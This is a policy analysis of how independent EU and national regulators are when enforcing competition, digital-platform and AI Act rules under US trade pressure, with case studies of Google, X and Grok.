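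In 2024 the General Court annulled Google's €1.49 billion fine over AdSense for Search, which places Google's advertisements on other websites. It held that the Commission had not examined the duration of Google's contracts carefully enough. The Court of Justice may reverse that ruling. On 12 November 2026 Advocate General Juliane Kokott advised it that the ruling demanded too much of the Commission, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google's €1.49B AdSense fine wrongly scrapped, says adviser*. Her opinion does not bind the Court, but the Court followed her in two earlier Google cases. By Macfarlanes' count in September 2025, the courts had removed €1.7 billion of the more than €11 billion that the Commission had fined Google for abusing its market power.

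These results should reassure a foreign company more than any rule about how commissioners behave. The judges do not need to know why the Commission brought a case, because a case with weak evidence fails whether or not it was politically motivated. Challenging the motive directly is much harder. Küsters explains that the company would have to prove a "misuse of powers", meaning that the Commission acted exclusively or mainly for a purpose other than the one for which it has the power.

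But court review is slow. Intel waited 15 years, and Google changed the AdSense contracts in 2016, at least a decade before the courts will finish reviewing them. An appeal does not normally suspend the order to change the product, so a company that wins gets its money back but can't recover the years it spent running its business differently.

### Cases that never reach a judge

Courts review decisions, and there was none to review between 1 and 5 September 2025, while the Commission was holding back the Google fine. If the Commission had held it back for three years, Google would have had no decision to appeal and would not have wanted to challenge the delay.

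The losers would have been publishers, whose complaint had prompted the investigation. In ordinary antitrust cases, the Commission may choose its priorities, but it must apply objective criteria and give reasons, and complainants can challenge those reasons in court if it formally rejects their complaint. According to Küsters, fear of a tariff would not be a legitimate reason. But the Commission is unlikely to cite it, and the courts have consistently refused to order the Commission to open a case.

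Complainants are in an even weaker position under the Digital Markets Act, which gives them no right to complain formally, receive a reasoned decision or see the file. Küsters thinks they may have a better argument than under the older competition rules, because under the Act the Commission "shall take the necessary actions" to monitor compliance. Nobody has yet tested this argument in court.

Full review therefore protects a foreign company from an unjustified fine, but it does not make the commitment to enforce credible. Court review of Austrian arrest warrants has the same limitation. In Bruegel's enforcement game, the United States gains when the EU decides not to enforce, and an appeal to the EU courts in Luxembourg cannot reverse that decision.

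### Is the Commission harder on foreigners?

If the commissioners used competition law to protect European industry, a bias against foreign buyers might appear in merger cases, where the Commission reviews many foreign and European buyers under the same rules. Two studies looked for such a bias and reached different conclusions.

*Is European M&A Regulation Protectionist?* (Aktas, de Bodt and Roll, 2007) used share prices to study large mergers that the Commission reviewed in the 1990s. Rivals' shares should rise when a merger that lets companies raise prices is announced, because rivals can usually charge more too, and fall when the merger creates a more efficient competitor. A regulator that cares about consumers should therefore worry mainly about mergers that benefit rivals. The study found that the Commission was more likely to intervene when the buyer was foreign and European rivals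 stood to lose, which looks like protectionism.

Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick (2018), in *Is EU Merger Control Used for Protectionism?*, assembled data on more than 5,000 mergers notified to the Commission from 1990 to 2014. They compared how often the Commission challenged foreign and European buyers, allowing for other differences between the deals. They found no evidence of systematic protectionism. If anything, the Commission was less likely to challenge a foreign buyer.

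Both results could be correct. Bradford and colleagues measured the treatment of foreign buyers in general, while Aktas and colleagues looked for harsher treatment when a deal threatened a European rival. A regulator that approved hundreds of harmless foreign deals and blocked a few threatening ones would look fair on average. The Commission may also have changed. In 2002 the General Court annulled three of its merger prohibitions, and the EU rewrote its merger rules two years later, so a study of the 1990s describes a different regime.

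Each method also has its own weakness. Rivals' shares can fall because investors expect the merged company to drive those rivals out of business and then raise prices, which is a good reason to intervene. This was part of the Commission's concern about the merger of General Electric and Honeywell. Foreign buyers may compete less with the European companies they want to buy, which would explain why the Commission challenges their deals less often.

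The larger study is the better evidence about merger control as a whole, and it counts against the claim that the Commission routinely targets American companies. But it covers only mergers up to 2014. Six of the seven companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act are American, and the seventh, ByteDance, is Chinese. Nobody can run the same test on enforcement of that Act, because there is no European gatekeeper to compare them with.

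### Counting decisions under the Digital Markets Act

Küsters tried to measure whether the Commission enforced the Digital Markets Act less firmly after Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. He used an academic database of official documents about the Act to compare the 10.5 months before the inauguration, starting when the Act's main duties took effect in March 2024, with the 16.5 months after it. Total activity rose by 18%, from 3.44 to 4.05 documents a month, but formal decisions fell by 37%, from 1.34 to 0.85 a month.

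Multiplying Küsters's monthly rates for each type of document by the length of each period gives document counts that add up exactly to his totals.

| Type of document | Before (10.5 months) | After (16.5 months) | Change in monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal decisions | 14 | 14 | −37% |
| Press releases | 12 | 27 | +42% |
| Compliance reports | 7 | 12 | +9% |
| Other | 3 | 14 | +193% |
| Total | 36 | 67 | +18% |

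The 37% fall therefore comes from 14 decisions in each period, but the second period was longer. To keep up the earlier rate, the Commission would have needed to make 22 decisions after the inauguration, eight more than it did. If decisions came at random and at a constant rate, the shorter first period would still contain at least half of the 28 about one time in six, so the fall is not firm evidence of a change.

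The count also gives every decision the same weight. The Commission imposed no fines under the Act before the inauguration, but fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million three months afterward, in April 2025. Many experts thought these amounts were low, but a company would surely mind one such fine more than several procedural decisions.

Küsters acknowledges that the figures do not prove political influence. He says they could also reflect a shortage of staff, or the many decisions a new law needs at the start, when the Commission has to settle which companies and services it covers. His vocabulary analysis gives the second explanation some support, since the earlier documents often use words such as "subsidiaries" and "rebuttal", which belong to disputes about which companies are gatekeepers. The database is also a selection rather than a complete record.

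He places more weight on a fall in public workshops, from 12 in the earlier record to four in the later one, and says that the age of the law cannot explain it. The law's age probably explains at least part of the fall, because the Commission held several workshops while preparing to apply the Act and another round in March 2024, when the gatekeepers first had to explain how they would comply.

In his most worrying example, he wrote in June 2026 that the Commission had prepared a substantial fine on Google over its search engine but had not issued it, reportedly because the college had intervened under American pressure. The Commission issued it on 23 July, as part of the €890 million penalty that led Trump to announce a trade investigation. Of that total, €460 million was for favouring Google's own services in search results, and the rest was for restrictions on app developers. The White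 House announced a new round of tariffs on more than 60 countries the same day, according to Superville and Binkley. Ribera spoke of a "duty to defend rule of law" (The Irish Times, *EU fines Google €890m in test of Donald Trump's threats*, 2026). The US trade representative replied that the fine created uncertainty for the trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026).

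The search decision was detailed, at 153 pages on nine Google services, but not severe. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, puts the fine at 0.13% of Alphabet's turnover, although the Act allows up to 10%. The decision also made no finding about AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search results. The enforcer may have left them out because it was cautious about new legal questions or because it was afraid.

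## How insulated the enforcers of the EU AI Act are

The commissioners who delayed Google's advertising fine in September 2025 also make the final enforcement decisions about the largest AI developers. The AI Act puts the Commission in charge of general-purpose AI models and many chatbots, and leaves most other AI systems to national market surveillance authorities. European judges have asked whether a politician could influence a specific case handled by prosecutors or data protection authorities, and the AI Act does little to rule out such influence over its own enforcers.

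### What Article 70 requires

Article 70 of the Act guarantees the independence of national authorities in two sentences. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias" to safeguard the objectivity of their work, and their members must refrain from any action incompatible with their duties. The article does not ban instructions from ministers, fix a term of office or limit the reasons for dismissal. The explanatory recital, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 154*, repeats these requirements and adds only a duty of confidentiality.

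Two older EU laws are stricter than the AI Act. Harfst, Mast and Schulz point out in *Independence as a Desideratum* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the GDPR requires "complete independence" of data protection authorities, and that Article 50 of the Digital Services Act requires it of digital services coordinators, the national bodies that enforce that law. Lawmakers had both texts when they wrote the AI Act, so they probably left out "complete" on purpose.

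Article 70 of the AI Act requires authorities to be independent but omits the word "complete", and the effect of that omission is disputable. In its 2010 ruling against Germany, the Court of Justice said that independence, for a public body, normally means acting freely, without instructions or pressure. On that reading, Article 70 already forbids a minister to direct a case. But the Court also relied on the word "complete" when it rejected Germany's claim that authorities need only be independent of the companies they supervise. A government that wants to keep its inspectors inside a ministry can also argue that the AI Act is a product safety law, and that ministries have long inspected products. Both readings remain possible until the Court interprets Article 70.

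### The stricter rule for police and border systems

The Act does require full independence for some sensitive systems. The European Commission's *Article 74* requires member states to put their data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions, in charge of overseeing high-risk AI used in policing, border control, justice and elections. Those conditions, set by a 2016 directive on police data, closely match the GDPR's and include a ban on taking outside instructions, protection from dismissal and a separate public budget.

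The July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, seems to have left a gap in this rule. In the European Commission's text, Article 75 excludes systems that law enforcement authorities provide from the AI Office's remit, but not systems that a company provides to them. On a literal reading, a developer that used its own model to build an evidence-assessment tool and sold it to police forces would answer to the AI Office, which has none of these guarantees. A rival that built the same tool on another developer's model would answer to an independent national authority. In both cases, the police, as users of the tool, would stay under the national authority. These rules apply only from December 2027, so lawmakers still have time to close the gap.

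| | Ordinary national authority | National authority for police, border and justice systems | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Must act "independently"; no express ban on instructions | Express ban | No government may instruct the commissioners, but they can direct the Office |
| Dismissal | No protection in the Act | Only for serious misconduct or no longer meeting the conditions of the job | No protection in the Act for the Office's head |
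| Budget | "Adequate" resources | Adequate resources and a separate public budget | "Adequate" resources, subject to the EU's budget procedure |
| Court review | National courts | National courts | Court of Justice, which can also change a fine |

### Inside the AI Office

The text of the Omnibus, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds a promise of "adequate resources" for the Office to Article 64. The Office can recover the cost of its work from a company that has broken the rules on AI systems, but the fines go into the general EU budget. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising models by 2030. A commissioner could therefore slow down a case by leaving posts unfilled, without giving an order.

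A company accused of breaking the rules on AI systems has fairly good protection. The AI Office must send it preliminary findings, give it access to the file and publish the final decision. But the right of access does not cover the Office's internal documents or its letters to national authorities, so the company could not use it to find out whether a trade commissioner had sent the Office a note asking it to wait.

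AI Office inspections also get a weaker judicial check than Austrian arrest warrants, which a judge reviews afresh with the whole file. When national law requires a judge to approve an inspection, the judge may check only that it is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge can ask for explanations, but cannot demand the case file or question whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the decision to inspect was lawful.

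Some provisions make it harder for the Office to drop a case quietly. If a national authority has good reason to suspect a company under the Office's supervision, it can send a reasoned request, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act or explain why not. Once the Office opens a formal proceeding, it must close it with a published decision, even if it finds no breach. Complainants under the Digital Markets Act are worse off, since they have no right to a reasoned answer.

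The weakness is that the Omnibus sets no deadline for finishing a case, so the AI Office can leave one open indefinitely. The Office can also accept binding commitments from a company and end the case without a fine. This is often a sensible way to get a product fixed, but it would also be a convenient way to settle a case during a trade dispute.

### Where enforcement stood in December 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, along with power over the practices that the Act bans outright, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A European Commission implementing regulation sets the procedure for evaluating models and fining their providers, including how the Commission may use independent experts. The Office can also consult a panel of 60 outside scientists, according to the European Commission's *Commission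 starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, but the panel has only an advisory role.

The Office's first requests to model providers, on 24 August, were headed "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the news site Euractiv that they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Such questions place little burden on a company, so they are a poor test of whether the Commission would go through with a fine or a recall under American pressure.

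The Commission's public statements about this work do not help it look independent. A politician announced the first requests in comments to a news site. Cornelißen records that in September the Commission spokesman who raised the possibility of recalls also said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". That may well be true, but the spokesman speaks for the body that will judge the evidence, and a company could later quote the remark as proof that the Commission had made up its mind.

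The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has extended the Office's work to finished AI systems built on a model from the same company or a sister company, and to those in very large platforms and search engines. In the recitals, the lawmakers justify this by the reach of such systems and the need to be consistent with the Commission's work under the Digital Services Act.

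Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if the maker could have foreseen this and has no adequate safeguards. Only the AI Office can enforce this ban against xAI over Grok, because Grok runs on xAI's own model and is part of X. Under the Act, the decision belongs to commissioners who also negotiate with Washington, whereas no minister may instruct the Paris prosecutors who are investigating similar images under criminal law.

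The Omnibus did not necessarily make enforcement less independent overall, because some of the systems would otherwise have gone to national authorities under a minister's control.

### Italy's two agencies

Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, names two government agencies as the country's main AI authorities. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) approves the bodies that certify AI systems, and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) is the market surveillance authority. The central bank and the securities and insurance regulators handle systems used by financial firms.

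Italy's two agencies, ACN and AgID, are close to the government. Under the 2021 decree that created ACN, the prime minister appoints its director general and can dismiss them, after the cabinet has considered the matter. The prime minister, or a minister the prime minister chooses, supervises AgID. The 2025 law also placed a committee to coordinate the two agencies in the prime minister's office. This arrangement may be lawful under Article 70 of the AI Act, although it would clearly fail the independence test that the Court of Justice applies to data protection authorities.

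In March 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked parliament and the government for the role of enforcing the AI Act, arguing partly that it was already independent. The government preferred agencies with technical staff and a place in its digital policy. That preference was reasonable, but it also left the prime minister able to influence enforcement.

In November 2024, while the bill was still in parliament, the Commission sent Italy a detailed opinion, C(2024) 7814, which is a formal warning that a draft national law may conflict with EU law. It reminded Italy that the supervisors of AI in policing, migration, justice and elections need the same independence as data protection authorities. This rule comes from Article 74 and covers only part of the agencies' work, so the Commission did not find that a government agency can never supervise AI.

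Parliament kept AgID and ACN and added that the Garante's existing powers were unaffected. That clause alone does not give anybody the role that Article 74 creates. The agencies already answered to the government, and the law gave it twelve months to define their powers to inspect and penalise through implementing decrees.

Luxembourg's government took the opposite approach in its bill of December 2024, which proposed the country's data protection commission as the main market surveillance authority. The GDPR already gives the commissioners fixed terms and protects them from dismissal. Its ban on instructions covers only their data protection work, but a minister who can't remove them has little leverage over them in AI cases either. The drawback is that people who know privacy law may know little about testing a medical device or a recruitment tool.

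The choice matters less for the largest foreign developers than it did before the Omnibus, because the AI Office supervises their own chatbots throughout the EU. ACN would still supervise, for example, an American company that sells recruitment software built on another company's model.

### The Commission asks for more than it offers

The Commission told Italy to respect an independence standard that the Commission itself does not meet when it enforces the same Act. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, complain that at EU level "no equivalent independence requirement applies at all". This is slightly overstated, since the EU treaty forbids commissioners to take instructions from governments. But no barrier separates the officials who investigate a company from the commissioners who have other interests in the outcome.

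The double standard has some justification. A national authority answers to one government, which may want to protect a particular company or factory, while the college of commissioners resists pressure from any single country fairly well. According to Verfassungsblog, the Commission's 2020 proposal for the Digital Services Act left supervision of the largest platforms mainly to national coordinators. It was the member states that transferred this supervision to the Commission in 2021, possibly because they feared that national authorities would be too weak or too friendly to the companies, as critics said of GDPR enforcement.

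But the college protects enforcement less well from tariff pressure, as the Google case showed, and does little to restrain an ambitious commissioner. In 2024 Thierry Breton, then responsible for the Digital Services Act, published a letter warning Elon Musk about "harmful content" just before X broadcast an interview with Donald Trump, who was running for president. Civil society groups asked Breton to stop politicising the law. The same could happen with the AI Act, because no rule stops a commissioner from commenting on a model that the Office is examining.

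### How much power the EU may give an agency

The obvious remedy is a separate agency, but the Meroni doctrine limits what such an agency can do. In the 1950s, the authority that ran the European Coal and Steel Community let two private-law bodies in Brussels manage a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the charges they imposed. The Court of Justice held in 1958 that an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks, subject to its supervision, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy, because the delegate's choices would then replace those of the institution that the treaty had made responsible.

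The Court relaxed the doctrine in 2014. An EU regulation let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) impose emergency bans on short selling, the practice of selling borrowed shares in the hope that their price falls. The Court rejected Britain's argument that this gave an agency too much discretion, because ESMA could act only if something threatened markets or financial stability and national authorities had not dealt with it, and because judges could review its decisions. Bruegel summarises the ruling as allowing some discretion, provided that the law sets objective criteria and specific conditions.

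Supporters of a digital agency also cite AMLA, the anti-money-laundering authority that the EU created in 2024. It will directly supervise 40 large financial groups, issue binding decisions and impose fines. Its chair can be removed only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the post, and fees from the financial sector fund part of its work. AMLA shows that EU lawmakers think such an agency is legal, but it is weaker evidence of what judges think, since a law can stand for years before anyone challenges it.

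Bruegel considers the AI Act fairly safe under the Meroni doctrine, because it works like a product law and gives its enforcer little discretion. This is convincing for duties such as keeping a model's documentation up to date, but much less so for the duty to reduce systemic risks, where the enforcer has to judge whether a developer's safeguards against, say, large-scale cyberattacks are good enough. Bruegel itself says that assessing such measures is complex and may involve some subjectivity. Politicians can most easily influence the decisions that leave the most room for judgement, so an agency would be most useful for the same decisions where its legal basis is weakest.

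### Which laws should leave the Commission

Mario Mariniello, writing for Bruegel in March 2026, wants an agency for the Digital Services Act but not yet for the AI Act. He thinks the Digital Services Act needs one most because disputes about free speech expose it to the most political pressure. Its rules are also settled enough for another body to apply. He would copy AMLA's structure. He estimates that the agency would need 200 to 250 staff for 21 large platforms and search engines, and would take three or four years to set up.

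He considers the AI Act too unstable. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not mention general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them in a hurry after ChatGPT appeared. The Commission then proposed to amend the Act before all of it had taken effect. He argues that while the rules keep changing, the people who write them should work alongside those who enforce them. For the Digital Markets Act, he fears that an agency would lose touch with the Commission's competition department, and that the two might punish a company twice for the same conduct.

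Zenner, who runs the office of a German member of the European Parliament, and Koomen, an independent analyst, propose a single Digital Enforcement Agency for all three laws. They would start with a forum where existing regulators coordinate, then convert the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, which manages EU funding programmes, into the new agency during the 2028–2034 budget period. They expect the AI Act to be settled enough by then, having applied for about two years. A treaty change would eventually make the enforcers fully independent.

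They answer Mariniello's point about expertise by saying that the Commission's AI and platform teams have struggled to coordinate on problems such as deepfakes, even though they already work in the same institution. The Omnibus gives them another argument, because it made the AI Office responsible for AI inside very large platforms so that the Commission could apply the AI Act and the Digital Services Act together. Under Mariniello's plan, an agency would supervise X as a platform while the Commission supervised Grok, and the two would have to agree on where the platform ended and Grok began.

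The plan for a single agency has its own problems. Its summary promises "no standalone legislative proposal", but the detailed plan requires amendments to several existing laws and a new law to found the agency, because an executive agency may not enforce rules against companies. About 350 of the agency's 450 to 500 staff would come from the Commission, but the 350 figure is based on planned posts rather than current employees. Bertuzzi notes in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* that Brussels and national governments have resisted similar ideas because they did not want to lose powers or pay for a new body.

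Under both plans, the Commission would still decide which companies the rules cover. For AI, Zenner and Koomen would let it choose which models count as posing a systemic risk and so carry the heaviest duties. A foreign government could no longer ask the Commission to drop a fine, but could still ask it not to designate a model. This is a smaller weakness, because designation happens once for each model and in public, so a suspicious omission would be easier to notice than a case that was never opened.

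Zenner and Koomen offer the better remedy for stalled cases. Their agency would have a legal deadline for each stage of an investigation. If it missed one, it would have to notify an oversight board, and a board of appeal could then set a binding date for completion. Independent agencies can be slow too, as critics of the Irish data protection authority argue, and a deadline helps whatever the reason for the delay.

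Writing about the Digital Services Act in 2025, Harfst, Mast and Schulz discuss a new agency and a body modelled on the European Central Bank. They also describe a less drastic option, keeping the enforcement team in the Commission but giving it its own legal protection. Eurostat, the statistical office, is a precedent because its director-general may not take instructions on certain statistical tasks. They warn that the Commission could still apply pressure through appointments and budgets, and that an enforcement team would lack the support Eurostat's position has in the EU treaties.

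This option would probably be the quickest to adopt for the AI Act, but a ban on instructions would not be enough by itself. The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, so in law there is no separate official for the ban to protect. Lawmakers would first have to authorize an official, such as the Office's director, to open cases and sign decisions without the approval of the college of commissioners.

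### The case for keeping enforcement in the Commission

Mariniello's argument from expertise is stronger for AI than for most industries. Models change within months, and an official who has just examined one knows which parts of the law are out of date. Good specialists are also scarce, and splitting them between an agency and the Commission could leave both with too few. The split matters less if the agency's staff help draft new rules, but Bruegel warns that the Commission may not listen to them.

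The Commission also has more political weight than an agency would. If the US government retaliated over a fine on OpenAI, the Commission could offer concessions elsewhere or threaten tariffs of its own, while the head of an agency could do neither. That inability is an advantage in the commitment game, but a government that wants to punish the EU anyway would find the agency an easier target than the Commission.

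The most serious argument is about accountability for very large decisions. A fine affects one company, but recalling a widely used model would also affect the hospitals, schools and businesses that rely on it. Whoever makes that decision would have to weigh those losses against the danger, and it is reasonable to want them to answer to an elected parliament. The European Parliament can force the Commission to resign, whereas ESMA and AMLA are legally accountable only to the Court of Justice.

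In practice, this accountability is weak. Parliament can only dismiss all the commissioners at once, and it needs a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, so it is unlikely to do so over one AI case. Some enforcement work is also less political than the rest. An agency could investigate, establish whether a company had broken the rules and impose fines. The Commission could keep the decision to recall a model, which most needs political judgement, and be required to give public reasons for it. Politicians would then have much less influence over the rest of enforcement.

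### The reviews in Article 112

Under *Article 112* of the AI Act, the European Commission must report by 2 August 2028 on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. By 2 August 2029, it must assess the structure of enforcement and whether an EU agency is needed. A further assessment is due in 2031. The Omnibus did not change these dates.

So the Commission will be judging whether to give up its own powers. It must publish the 2029 report, and the Parliament and national governments can press it for a proposal but cannot introduce one themselves. Zenner and Koomen want a detailed plan ready before then so that the review does not produce a hasty one. Some governments are interested in a single EU digital regulator, which ministers from 13 member states discussed in October 2025, according to Bruegel.

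AMLA gives an idea of how long the rest would take. The Commission proposed it in July 2021, the EU created it in June 2024, and it should be fully operational about four years after that. If the Commission proposed an AI agency in August 2029 and the process took as long, the agency would be fully operational in about 2036.

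## How foreign AI companies respond to different enforcers

The AI Office has so far mostly sent questions, so there is little to learn yet from how companies respond to it. But foreign AI companies have dealt with many other enforcers, whose protection from politicians ranges from strong to almost none. If that protection matters, companies should have responded differently to the better-protected enforcers.

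### Three explanations and what they predict

If actual independence lowers defiance, a company can be expected to cooperate more with an enforcer that politicians cannot influence than with one they can, and to accuse the independent enforcer of political motives less often. The company's home government can be expected to leave that enforcer alone, because threats cannot stop its cases.

If companies respond to an enforcer's perceived independence, their responses should vary with its reputation. A company that resists because it thinks politicians are running the case would probably say so, and would probably resist more after news of political interference, such as the Commission's four-day pause of Google's advertising fine in September 2025.

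The remaining possibility is that companies respond mainly to factors other than the enforcer's independence, such as the size of the market, the penalty, whether the case concerns speech, and how much help they expect from their home government. Equally independent enforcers would then get very different responses, because a company would fight only where it had a lot to lose by complying.

All three could be partly true, so the useful cases are those where they predict different things.

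### X and Ofcom

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January 2026 about the sexual images Grok was making and gave the company four days to explain itself. X answered by the deadline, according to RTTNews. Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act 2023 on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the possible penalties as a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and, in the most serious cases, a court order that blocks the site in Britain or cuts off its payments and advertising.

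The investigation covers X but not xAI, the company that built Grok. In February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Two weeks later Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok, using accounts and devices it controlled.

X then made a surprisingly large concession on a different subject. In May it promised Ofcom it would review suspected illegal hate and terrorist posts within 24 hours on average, assess at least 85% of them within 48 hours, and report on its performance every quarter. The Next Web's *Musk's X commits to UK regulator on hate speech* adds that X agreed to restrict groups banned in Britain. By October X had met its speed targets, but Ofcom still had serious concerns about how well it removed such content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

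X also gave way on age checks. Ofcom had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes open pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. X fixed this immediately. It benefited from cooperating, because in October Ofcom dropped the child-protection duties from the investigation without making any finding on them.

X has done less about the images that started the case. Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok in October, but according to The News International, Reuters reported findings that Grok still made sexualised images of people when the user said those people had not consented. By 14 October, nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision.

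X has a reputation for fighting rules on speech, but it agreed with Ofcom, an independent regulator, on how quickly it would review reports of illegal speech. This is the most favorable evidence for the argument that independence lowers defiance. However, Elon Musk still accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship, as if ministers, not Ofcom, were running the case. Either he did not know that Ofcom was independent, or its independence did not affect what he wanted to say.

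The penalties may explain X's behaviour just as well. TechRound reports that ministers had promised to back Ofcom if it used its blocking powers, and a block would cost X a large market. Companies with nothing to lose in Britain respond differently to the same regulator. The American message board 4chan refused to pay an Ofcom fine of £20,000 and sued Ofcom in a US court. In October 2026 Ofcom's head of online safety, Oliver Griffiths, told a House of Lords committee that collecting fines from foreign sites without British assets "can be particularly challenging". In *Online Safety Act*, Griffiths (2026) asked for the power to seek a blocking order against a site solely for not paying a fine.

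### Were the American threats against Britain empty?

In January 2026, the US State Department threatened Britain over Ofcom's investigation of X. Bruegel called the threats empty because the British government "has no control over OFCOM's investigative and fining powers". This is right about individual cases, since no minister can order Ofcom to close the investigation or reduce a fine.

But ministers have other powers that a foreign government might want them to use. Ofcom writes codes of practice under the Online Safety Act, and a company that follows the measures in a code counts as complying with the duties the code covers. Before a code goes to Parliament, the responsible minister can direct Ofcom to change the draft for exceptional reasons. The Act's list of permitted reasons includes relations with the government of another country. The minister normally has to explain the direction,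 but may withhold the explanation if publishing it would harm those relations.

This power is almost the opposite of the open, embarrassing override that Majone proposed. A minister responding to an American threat could not lawfully use it to end the case against X, but could use it to weaken the standard that Ofcom applies to X and every other American platform afterwards. The minister also sets strategic priorities that Ofcom must take into account, and appoints its chair. A government with a majority in the House of Commons can ask Parliament to amend the Act.

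The threats could not stop this one investigation, but if Washington wanted looser rules for American companies in general, it was threatening people who could change them.

Ofcom carried on with the case after the threat, as Bruegel would expect. But British ministers wanted it to carry on, and *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, reports that Ofcom was under political pressure to move quickly. Because the government supported the case, the episode provides very little evidence about whether insulating a regulator from the government works. Testing that would require a case in which the government wanted to give in to a threat but couldn't.

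### Two Irish regulators

X's European business is based in Dublin, where it deals with the Data Protection Commission (DPC) and the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. EU law requires both to act with "complete independence", but X has treated them very differently.

In November 2026 the DPC asked X to stop training AI models on information about other people that Grok Bot, X's AI agent, had gathered, calling the practice a serious concern. X suspended it and confirmed this to Politico, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). In 2024 X had stopped training Grok on Europeans' posts only after the DPC went to the High Court, so X had reason to expect court action if it refused the new request.

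The Data Protection Commission (DPC) often asks companies for changes before trying to compel them. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers five years in which it supervised AI projects by engaging with companies and making recommendations. A separate DPC inquiry into sexual images made by Grok, opened in February 2026, could lead to a large fine. X's willingness to pause one kind of training doesn't indicate how it would react to such an inquiry.

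Coimisiún na Meán has mostly dealt with X in court. It is investigating how X handles user complaints, and an adverse finding could lead to a fine of up to 6% of turnover. In June 2026 Musk tried to halt the investigation (The Irish Times, *Irish media regulator believes Elon Musk has 'decisive influence' over X*, 2026), and in July X brought further cases against the regulator (The Irish Times, *X launches fresh court challenges against Coimisiún na Meán*, 2026). In October X lost a challenge that accused the regulator of exceeding its powers (The Irish Times, *Elon Musk's 'X' loses High Court challenge handling of complaints*, 2026).

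The Irish regulator has not backed down. In September it opened another investigation, this one into X's age checks and parental controls, which could lead to a fine of up to 10% of turnover. Dina (2026), in *Irish regulator probes X over age checks*, notes that X had already won permission to appeal against the code that sets the rules on both.

The cost of complying better explains the different responses to the two regulators. Neither actual nor formal independence can explain them, since both regulators are in the same country and have similar guarantees. Pausing one source of training data costs X little, while accepting a finding about its complaints system could cost it several percent of its turnover. Companies treat the DPC the same way as the media regulator when it asks for something expensive. TikTok went to court over the DPC's €530 million fine and ban on data transfers to China,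 and by June 2026 the DPC was reconsidering the ban after a court ruling (The Irish Times, *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*, 2026).

Speech may matter too, since complaints to the media regulator are often about posts. But X accepted Ofcom's hate speech targets, so it evidently does not resist every regulator that deals with speech.

### X and the Commission

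The European Commission is the least insulated enforcer that X faces in Europe. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the grounds were X's misleading paid blue checkmarks, its inadequate database of advertisements, and its failure to give researchers proper access to public data.

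Musk responded by calling for the abolition of the EU and shutting the Commission's advertising account on X. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* notes that the Commission had not paid to use the account for two years. X said that the Commission had breached its right to a defence and that this suggested "prosecutorial bias", according to AFP's *X appeals EU's 120-mn-euro fine over digital content violations*. When the Commission opened its investigation of Grok in January 2026, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee called its actions "a pretext", in a post reproduced by Brussels Signal (2026).

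Meanwhile, X did most of what the law required. TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026) reports that X had paid the fine by March. By then X had also proposed changes to the checkmarks. The payment is weaker evidence of obedience than it seems, because a company that appeals must either pay or provide a financial guarantee.

X's planned changes are better evidence. In July the Commission accepted a plan under which X will improve its advertising database, give eligible researchers free access to public data, and stop using its terms of service to forbid them to collect that data themselves. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an outside audit. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) discloses that the board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient,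 mainly because of weaknesses in the audit, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points. One could suspect the Commission, a political body, of settling for less than the independent regulators wanted, though an independent regulator tired of a two-year investigation might have done the same.

X, xAI and Musk also went to court, where their arguments are much more restrained than their public statements. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises the eight pleas filed by X.AI Holdings, xAI's parent company. Three concern whether the Commission can hold the company responsible for X. Others concern access to the file, the meaning of the Act's rules and the calculation of the fine. Free speech appears once, in an argument about how to interpret the rule on deceptive design.

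None of the eight pleas alleges a political motive or a misuse of powers, so the accusation matters more in public than in the case. The lawyers may still think politics influenced the fine, but have left out the claim because they did not expect it to win.

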